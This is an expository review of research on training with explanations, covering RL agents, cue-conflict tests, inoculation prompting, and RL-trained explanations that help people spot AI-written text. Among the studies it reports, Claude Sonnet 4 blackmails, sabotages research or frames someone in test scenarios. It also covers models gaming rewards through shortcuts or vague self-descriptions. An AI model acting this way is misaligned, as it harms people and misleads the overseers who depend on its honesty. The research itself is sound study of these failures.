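An agent's network has parts that process the image and store what the agent has seen, and these shared parts feed several outputs. One chooses the next move, and Lampinen and colleagues added another that produces a sentence. When the agent stood next to an object, it had to predict the object's description. After making its choice, it had to predict why the choice was right or wrong, for example "Correct because it is uniquely red". A program generated the target sentences, and training adjusted the network's predictions to match them more closely.

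The agents never received the sentences as input, and their predictions did not feed into their choice of move. The explanations could affect their behaviour only by changing the shared parts of the network. These parts have to carry information about colour to predict the word "red", and the output that chooses moves can then use that information too. The agents needed no explanations during the test.

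The bank clerk can hear a rule once and apply it, whereas the agents had to learn what the words meant through many repetitions. When Lampinen and colleagues gave agents the sentences as input instead of training them to predict the sentences, the agents did no better than those without explanations. Agents that both received and predicted the sentences did worse than agents that only predicted them, presumably because they could copy the sentence without learning anything about the objects.

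It is less clear whether the agents learned a reason or just became better at seeing the named feature. In the colour group, both the descriptions of objects and the reasons given after each choice mentioned colour. Lampinen and colleagues compared the effects of descriptions and reasons on other tasks, but not on this one. In the version with a single odd feature, practice at seeing features was not enough. Agents that spent half their episodes finding an object with a stated property, such as "red", learned to pick the odd one out no better than agents without this practice.

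Explanations also helped agents learn to work out which cue mattered. In another task, only one feature earned rewards in each episode, and that feature changed between episodes. An agent first visited three rooms where it could use a magic wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture, creating an odd one out to test. A fourth room then separated the three cues. Agents trained with explanations scored 96.9% in easy episodes and 90.5% in hard ones, while agents trained without them scored about 24%, roughly what random choice among four objects would give. The agents had practised on rooms with separated cues, so their success is not evidence that they could handle a new kind of scene.

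### What had to vary during training

The odd one out always differed in all three features, but Lampinen and colleagues note that particular colours, shapes and textures recombined across episodes. A red triangle might be the odd one out in one room and a red square in the next. The 19 colours, 11 shapes and 6 textures make 1,254 possible objects.

This variation allowed the agents to learn what the words meant. An agent could link "red" to colour because the word went with red objects of every shape. If every red object had been a striped triangle, every blue object a dotted square, and so on, "red" would have labelled triangles just as well as red things. The colour group and the shape group would then have received the same training with different words, and would have had no reason to follow different features.

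The experiment therefore shows only that when two features always occur together, an explanation can determine which one an agent uses to pick the odd one out, provided the agent can learn from other variation what the explanation refers to. Someone who already knows the words, like the people in Ito's experiment, doesn't need that variation.

Agents had probably seen most of the individual objects during training, since each room used two of the 1,254, but they had never seen an object that was odd in one feature and ordinary in the others. The test therefore measures how agents handle new combinations of "odd" and "ordinary". It provides little evidence about how they handle colours and shapes they have never seen together.

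### Which cue, and how the agent uses it

An agent that follows the explained feature may still be relying on remembered examples. Suppose it remembers whether each object was odd or ordinary in colour, shape and texture, and that in training the targets were odd in all three and the other objects in none. In the context model, let a mismatch in colour multiply similarity by 0.1 and a mismatch in shape or texture multiply it by 0.9. An object that is odd only in colour then has a similarity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the remembered targets and 0.1 to the other objects, so its predicted chance of being a target is 89%. An object that is odd only in shape has a similarity of 0.09 to the targets and 0.9 to the other objects, so its predicted chance is 9%.

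If all mismatches counted equally, the model would be equally likely to choose any of the three odd objects. The explanations must therefore have had some effect, but they may have changed how much a feature counts when the model judges similarity. The test can't distinguish this from learning the rule "choose the odd colour".

Dasgupta and colleagues call this type of training "cue conflict". It shows which feature a learner prefers, but a learner that uses rules and one that judges by resemblance to whole examples can have the same preference. To separate preference from reliance on whole examples, they compared cue conflict with the two kinds of training described earlier, in which the test item's value for the irrelevant feature is either new (zero-shot) or familiar from only one category (partial exposure).

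The film reviews supplied one set of results. The test always used reviews of one sentiment, called B here, that contained the word "film":

| Condition | Training reviews of sentiment A | Training reviews of sentiment B | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | all contain "film" | none contain "film" | 19.7% |
| Zero-shot | none contain "film" | none contain "film" | 84% |
| Partial exposure | half contain "film" | none contain "film" | 30.1% |

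The cue conflict result shows that the word was easier for the networks to learn than the sentiment. When both predicted the answer perfectly in training, the networks followed the word about 80% of the time when the two conflicted. With partial exposure, the word was no longer enough, because half of the A reviews and all of the B reviews lacked it. The networks had to learn something about sentiment to tell these reviews apart, but they also kept using the word.

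Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on whole examples by subtracting the partial-exposure score from the zero-shot score. They checked this measure on artificial data with learners whose methods they knew. A model that could only draw a straight boundary between the categories scored zero, as a learner that uses a rule should. A model that classified each new point by its closeness to the training points scored high, and small neural networks scored in between.

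For the reviews, the difference is 54 percentage points, but some of it may come from the networks' tendency to rely on a word that is easy to learn. In photographs of faces, the difference also depended on how easy each feature was to learn. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated, from only six pairs of features, that the difference would still be above zero if both features were equally easy.

Lampinen's test does not show whether explanations would stop the networks from using the word when the training data make it unnecessary. Adding explanations about sentiment to both cue conflict and partial exposure would test this. If accuracy with partial exposure also rose, from 30% to near 84%, the networks would have stopped using the word. If accuracy rose only under cue conflict, the explanations would have changed which feature the networks preferred when the data allowed either.

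### A stated reason in the training answers

Both experiments are from 2022 and used networks much simpler than today's language models. A language model has learned what "red" means before anyone teaches it a task, so a single sentence might be enough to determine which policy it learns. The newer experiments partly support this, although none of those described here repeats Lampinen's design.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on maths questions whose answers ended with the result in a box. These examples fit two policies equally well, "box the answer to a maths question" and "box every final answer". The test used other questions, such as requests for gift advice. After training on the examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer began with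 a sentence saying that the writer always boxes the final answer, the figure was 94.5%.

The content of that sentence explains only part of the increase. When de la Fuente and Conmy replaced it with the remark that this was one question from a larger set of problems, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. The remark never mentions boxes but produced 62% of the increase, and they have no explanation for this. With other irrelevant sentences, the model boxed at least 21.5% of its answers. Stating the policy therefore raised the rate by at least 32 percentage points more than any irrelevant sentence they tried.

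The reason may also work differently than it did in Lampinen's agents. What a language model writes next depends on what it has already written, so if it has learned to start with "I always box my final answer", it can follow that sentence as an instruction. Putting the sentence at the start of the model's answer during the test made it more likely to use a box. The model also boxed 97.4% of its answers after training that never directly rewarded it for producing the boxed part.

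The model still boxed answers to other questions when the reason could appear in any of the first five sentences of the training answers. But the final answer usually comes last, so the model could still have read the reason before answering. To test whether the reason has changed how the model decides, a tester could place the reason after the answer in training, or stop the model from writing it in the test.

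A sentence stating a different rule would be a better control than an irrelevant sentence. Half of the models could train on "I always box my final answer" and the other half on "I box my final answer when the question is about maths". Both sentences fit the training examples and use nearly the same words. If the models learn from the meaning of the sentences, only the first group should box its answers when asked for gift advice. Lampinen and colleagues had this kind of control because their groups differed only in the feature that the explanations named.

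### Better reasons or just more text

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rate how natural, complete and relevant the replies in a conversation were. Using six sets of conversations, they compared training on scores alone with training on scores and written explanations. The explanations reduced errors in all 18 comparisons. Some explanations made of random words helped too, if they shared vocabulary with the real ones.

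Lampinen and colleagues found no benefit when they gave their agents explanations unrelated to the room. That result evidently doesn't extend to every kind of learner. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text acts as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The models trained on scores alone often began to do worse on new conversations after one pass through the data, while those trained with explanations did not.

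The test conversations came from the same sets as the training conversations, so these results don't show what happens when cues that usually appear together are separated. Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ludan and colleagues as evidence that explanations make language models less dependent on misleading correlations. Given the result with random words, a tester who finds such a benefit should check whether scrambled explanations also produce it.

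De la Fuente and Conmy also compared different reasons for the same advice by training Qwen3.5-4B on answers about food, pets and pest control. Some answers justified their advice by citing animals' suffering, and others gave the same advice for practical reasons. Models trained on the first kind later expressed more concern for animals, but only those models had been trained to express it. The comparison scored how much concern the answers expressed, so it doesn't show that the reasons changed what the models recommended.

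Anthropic has reported that training its models on examples of good behaviour worked much better when the examples included reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced this to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

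The second set of examples may have been better in other ways, because the researchers produced it by giving the model extra instructions. Still, the similarity between the training examples and the test situations probably can't explain the whole effect. In another set of training conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These were much less like the test situations, where the model itself had to act, but they reduced the rate just as much with far less text.

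The situations differ in too many ways at once to test recombined cues. Suppose the training examples always involve both a plan to deceive someone and a risk of getting caught. A model that has learned to avoid deception and one that has learned to avoid getting caught will behave the same in training. The tester would need some situations with deception but no risk, and others with risk but no deception, to find out whether the stated reasons had taught the model to use the right cue.

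The content of a reason may also matter less in some settings than in others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave models the same rules with different justifications or none, and found little difference in the models' later behaviour.

### When naming a feature has the opposite effect

In Lampinen's experiment, agents relied more on the feature that the explanations named. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found the reverse when the text was an instruction rather than something to predict. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered questions on other subjects in Spanish and in capital letters too.

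The researchers then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test. Models trained this way answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the models answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. Although the two habits always occurred together in training, the models mainly kept the one that the instruction did not name.

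Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the named habit more likely before any training. A model that has just read "You always speak in Spanish" is already likely to answer in Spanish, so learning to do so changes its weights little. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the weights still have to change for the model to produce them. Lampinen's agents had no such help in predicting the word "red", so their networks had to change.

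The instruction's effect depends on its meaning. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained models on computer code with hidden security flaws. Such training can make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. An instruction that mentioned the flaws reduced this effect, but a similar one that didn't mention them did not.

The same reversal is a plausible risk with a taught rule, though it may not occur, because Spanish and capitals are features of an answer and not cues for a decision. Suppose a tester trains a language model on payments that are all overseas and to new payees, with the instruction "Hold payments to new payees" before each one. The model can follow the instruction without learning much about payees. If the tester then removes the instruction, the model might decide by the account's location, which the teaching never mentioned.

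## Explanations rewarded for improving human decisions

A language model can learn to write explanations for people, with a reward that depends on whether its readers decide correctly. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model this way to help people judge whether a person or an AI system had written a short text.

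The human texts were 2,260 Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words each, written before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and wrote a new one of about the same length from the summary. Every explanation was a list of two to six cues in a fixed form, such as "Look for em dashes". The lists never gave a verdict, because Shu and colleagues wanted readers to go back to the text and decide for themselves.

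### From decisions to a reward

Training a model by trial and error takes far more explanations than people can read, so Shu and colleagues built a simulator that predicts how people would respond to each one. They first collected 21,263 real decisions from 2,452 volunteers on a public website, who saw explanations that three commercial language models had written for 2,712 of the texts. After each decision, the volunteers learned whether a person or an AI had written the text. Their decisions were right only 51.3% of the time, and they recognised 61.2% of the human texts and 41.2% of the AI texts.

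The researchers then used an open model, Qwen 3.6, to turn each text and its explanation into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small networks learned to use these numbers to predict how likely a reader was to answer "AI", and the simulator averaged their predictions. On texts not used in training, the simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions, compared with 60.8% for a version given only the text.

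The volunteers answered "human" about 60% of the time, so always predicting "human" would have worked almost as well as the text-only version. The simulator's ability to predict their answers therefore came almost entirely from the explanations.

Shu and colleagues put the highest possible score at 72.9%, because people who saw the same text and explanation often disagreed. This is the share of decisions that matched the most common decision for each pair of text and explanation. But that figure is hard to reconcile with the simulator's 71% accuracy on new decisions. With four decisions per pair, which is about the average, that accuracy implies a maximum of at least 75% by the same method. The paper does not discuss the mismatch, so the later trial with real readers is better evidence than the simulator's accuracy.

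The last step was to train Qwen 3.6 to write explanations. It saw a text without being told who had written it and produced eight explanations. For each one, the simulator estimated the probability q that a reader would decide correctly, and the reward was

r = 1 + ln q, with a minimum of −5.

Training made explanations with above-average rewards more likely and applied small penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model. An explanation with q = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.89, one with q = 0.5 gets 0.31, and one with q = 0.1 gets −1.30. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. The model therefore gains most by avoiding explanations that would mislead nearly everyone.

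### The trial with readers

Shu and colleagues then tested the explanations on 693 people, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 texts that had played no part in training. Each person saw explanations from one of four models. All four started as Qwen 3.6 but learned from different signals. The table gives estimated accuracy, adjusted for differences between readers and between texts:

| What the training rewarded | Human texts | AI texts | Overall |
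|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, predicted from human data | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions, predicted from a language model posing as readers | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Correct verdicts by the model itself | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |
| Explanations that a language model preferred | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |

The first group did 8.6 percentage points better than the next best, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Its readers were better at telling AI texts from human ones, not just more willing to answer "AI". They gave that answer for 60.7% of the AI texts and 33.4% of the human texts, a gap of 27 points, compared with 10 points in the next best group.

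The trial had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the new explanations help compared with reading the text alone. The earlier 51.3% can't serve as that baseline because those volunteers also had explanations, some of which may have been misleading.

The groups are also oddly uneven in size, with 230, 136, 119 and 208 members, in the order of the table. Shu and colleagues attribute this to random assignment, but giving everyone an equal chance of joining each group would almost never produce such uneven numbers. If the chances changed during the study, or if people left some groups before their first decision, the groups may have differed in more than their explanations.

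People's accuracy rose by about two percentage points over ten texts (0.009 in log-odds per text). The analysis estimated a single rate of improvement for all four groups, so it can't show whether people learned more from the rewarded explanations than from the others.

The reward didn't depend on people learning anything lasting. The simulator had no information about which explanations a reader had already seen, so an explanation that taught a reusable cue received no more reward than one that helped with a single text. In the trial, every text came with its own explanation, so nobody had to decide unaided, unlike some of the medical students after they trained with AI.

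The test texts also came from the same pool as the training texts. Shu and colleagues always kept a Reddit post and its AI version in the same part of the data, so no test text was a rewrite of a training text. But they divided the pairs without controlling which cues occurred together, and one model wrote all the AI texts under one set of instructions. Those instructions banned emojis and lists of three, for example, so the trained model may have learned cues that would not help with other AI writing.

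### Hints in the wording

An explanation can reveal the answer without stating it. Shu and colleagues describe an AI-written post whose supposed author is "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. An explanation could fairly describe that phrase as a neatly balanced emotional contrast, which suggests a machine, or as informal emotive language, which suggests a person.

In the original human data, people correctly identified 65.3% of AI texts when the explanation focused on features associated with AI, and 37.3% when it focused on features associated with people. They followed the explanation's wording about equally often whether it suggested the right answer (65.3% answered "AI") or the wrong one (62.7% answered "human"). As Shu and colleagues note, the texts in the two groups also differed, so the wording may not have caused the whole difference.

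Hints alone could still produce the trial's main result. The model that Shu and colleagues rewarded for its own verdicts got 85.7% of them right. If the wording of the best explanations hinted at the correct answer just as often, readers who followed the hints 69% of the time and did the opposite otherwise would score 0.857 × 0.69 + 0.143 × 0.31, or about 64%, without finding any cues in the text.

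Some published examples fit this account. In one AI-written text, a student asks for help with a project but doesn't want anyone to do it for them. The best model's explanation called this a "carefully balanced" disclaimer. The model trained on simulated readers described the same sentence as setting clear boundaries about academic integrity. "Balanced" is on the researchers' list of words that suggest AI authorship. The paper prints only four such texts, too few to show how often the trained model gives such hints.

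A word like "balanced" may also name a real cue. If AI posts tend to pair each feeling with its opposite, a reader can check the text for such pairs and use the same cue later. The trial can't distinguish readers who checked for pairs from readers who took the word as a hint about the answer.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measure how much an explanation helps one model, the simulator, predict another model's answer, while controlling for explanations that give the answer away. They first test whether the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, which they call label leakage. They then calculate the benefit separately for explanations that leak the answer and those that don't, and average the two results.

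Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 25 points, while the other 20 have no effect. The average benefit over all 100 is 20 points, but the adjusted score is 12.5. The separate figure of zero for explanations that don't leak is more useful, because it shows that the benefit came only from leaks.

A tester could adapt this check by showing people the explanations without the texts, removing any quotations, and asking who wrote each text. If people did nearly as well as they do with the texts, the cues would be adding little. Hase and colleagues don't consider an explanation bad just because it leaks the answer. Such a hint helps someone who only wants to know about the post in front of them, but it won't help them once the explanations stop.

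### A proposed test without explanations

A proposed experiment would teach readers two cues using texts that each contain only one of them, remove the explanations, and then test the readers on texts that contain both.

The post about the new job contrasts two feelings and uses informal emotional language, and both are suitable cues. The tester can write four versions of each post. "I am excited but also apprehensive" has only the contrast, "I'm so pumped" has only the informal language, "I'm pumped but pretty nervous too" has both, and "I start on Monday" has neither.

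Since the cues point to opposite answers, the teacher has to state which one decides when both are present. Otherwise, readers would be in the position of the bank clerk whose trainer forgot to mention travelling customers. Half of the readers would learn that the contrast decides, and the other half that informality decides. Everything else they see in practice would be the same:

| The post contains | Answer if the contrast decides | Answer if informality decides | Use |
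|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast only | bot | bot | practice |
| Informality only | person | person | practice |
| Neither | bot | bot | practice |
| Both | bot | person | test |

The "bot" should be an imaginary program whose habits the tester invents, and readers should know this. With real AI texts, the examples would often contradict the rule, and the tester would teach at least half of the readers a false way to spot AI writing. The explanations should use neutral wording, such as "two feelings joined by 'but'", because "neatly balanced" would hint at the answer.

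The practice explanations also need to be accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people predicted an AI system's decisions and received feedback over 20 practice trials. Only the group with fully correct explanations predicted the decisions reliably better than chance. Even the group whose explanations were 85% correct did not, so a fairly small share of wrong explanations may keep people from learning.

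Readers would practise with explanations and feedback until they were nearly always right. They would then judge new posts of all four kinds with neither explanations nor feedback. The ways of deciding that they might have learned predict different answers to the posts with both cues:

| How the reader decides | Told that the contrast decides | Told that informality decides |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the taught rule | bot | person |
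| Looks only for informality | person | person |
| Treats the two cues as cancelling out | bot | bot |
| Goes by the most similar practice post | same in both groups | same in both groups |

If the two groups give opposite answers to the same posts, each following the rule it was taught, readers are using what they were told about combining the cues. The posts and practice answers are identical for both groups, so neither can explain the difference. If both groups mostly answer "person", they are probably using the shortcut "informal means person", which gives the right answer to every practice post.

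Readers in the second group could get everything right with that shortcut, so their success alone would not show that they had learned the rule. The first group is the stricter test because no single cue fits both its practice posts and its test posts. The second group is still needed to show that the first group's answers depend on the teaching rather than on an impression that such posts sound artificial.

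The tester should look at each person's answers as well as the group averages. With twelve posts containing both cues, someone guessing would have only about a 2% chance of getting ten or more right. The tester would still need to do the usual checks for whether wrong answers came from a forgotten rule or an overlooked cue, and the new posts with only one cue would help identify a forgotten rule.

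The tester could evaluate Shu and colleagues' training method by giving the rule to both their trained model and an untrained one, then having each write the practice explanations. If the trained model's readers did better than the untrained model's readers while the explanations were in view, but no better on the later posts, the trained model's advantage would be in helping people with the text being explained.

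### Why the withheld pairs must change

A developer might go further and reward the model for how well people do on the withheld posts. If the same pair of cues were withheld in every round of training, the model could earn the reward by teaching readers the answer for that pair. For example, it might add "people who are pumped but nervous are bots" to its explanations of unrelated posts. Readers could then pass the test by remembering this item-specific shortcut from the model, without learning how to combine cues.

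The developer therefore has to withhold different pairs in each round. Suppose the taught rule ranks six cues, three that indicate a bot and three that indicate a person, and the highest-ranked cue in a post determines the answer. Nine pairs then combine a bot cue with a person cue. The developer could withhold two different pairs in each of three rounds and keep the last three for a final test that never affects the reward. If readers did well on the earlier pairs but badly on the last three, the model probably taught them the answers for the earlier pairs instead of the ranking.

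Each set of withheld pairs should include some with the answer "bot" and some with the answer "person". If "bot" were correct for every withheld post, the advice "answer 'bot' if you are unsure" would earn as much as the full ranking. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, found a related problem when they rewarded a model for describing its own behaviour consistently. Without further constraints, its descriptions often became principles such as "be safe", which fit almost any behaviour. They also found that if a model complies with every request in the training data, a vague description of when it refuses can score as well as a precise one.

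This kind of training would need new human data. Shu and colleagues built their simulator only from decisions people made with an explanation in front of them, so it can't predict what people do after the explanations are gone. Each person would have to judge perhaps 40 posts. In the original data collection, the average volunteer judged 8.7 texts and only 5% judged more than 25, so the developer would probably have to pay people. Each round would also need new readers, because earlier ones would already have seen some of the cues and their ranking.

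### Language models as stand-in readers

Using language models instead of people would make this much cheaper, but the results so far are discouraging. When Shu and colleagues asked Qwen 3.6 to judge the texts as a reader would, with the same kind of explanations, it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. Qwen could probably already recognise AI writing, so its decisions were a poor guide to which cues people need. Explanations trained on Qwen's decisions produced the 55.1% result in the trial.

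A stand-in can also do well even when the explanations help it little. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how another model would classify texts, for example by the writer's profession. Several types of explanation improved the predictions only slightly. On several sets of texts, the stand-ins scored above 70% given only a description of the task and the names of the categories.

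The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a stand-in that always chose the true category would score 50%. The actual stand-in scored 70%, so it must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors, without seeing any examples of the classifier's behaviour. The most likely reason is that the same texts mislead both models.

In one comparison, an explanation method linked dentists to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as signs against the category. The stand-ins scored the same with both methods. Explanations made more difference when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

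Hiding the category names stopped the stand-ins from relying on what they already knew, but the best "explanation" was then one that simply matched the names to the hidden categories, without describing how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues don't claim that the stand-ins ignored the explanations. They tested models with up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

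But explanations that help weaker stand-ins can mislead more capable ones. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts to find out what caused unusual responses from language models. One model misdescribed the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained two models on reports of such experiments to teach them to explain their own behaviour.

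Five other models then predicted whether particular edits would change a response. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of them. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues report that these explanations made confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The stronger predictors already did well from the original conversation, so trusting a wrong explanation was more likely to make them less accurate. A developer who chose explanations by how much they helped a weak model standing in for the reader could therefore choose ones that mislead a better-informed reader.

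Most of these tests leave the explanation in view, but the proposed experiment removes it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares the two situations for models that answered questions about a passage. With an explanation in view, GPT-5-mini became better at predicting a model's answer to another question about the same passage. Its share of exact predictions rose by 10 to 17 percentage points when the explanation named the sentence that had most influenced the first answer, and by 18 to 24 points when it showed the model's step-by-step reasoning.

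Hong and Roth then trained small models to imitate the answers, some with explanations and some without, and tested them all without explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped. For explanations that named influential parts of the passage, how much they helped while visible poorly predicted how much they helped after training, and in some cases the two were negatively related. This evidence is thin because each comparison appears to rest on three models and two closely related measures of accuracy. Hong and Roth also leave open how closely a language model's use of explanations resembles a person's.

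The proposed experiment could help to answer that question. A language model has no prior information about the imaginary bot's habits, and the two groups need opposite answers to the same posts, so a stand-in that ignores the explanations would give the same answers for both groups. If the stand-in follows the rule, the tester still has to compare its errors with those of real readers, because a stand-in that never forgets or overlooks a cue would make poor explanations look good enough.
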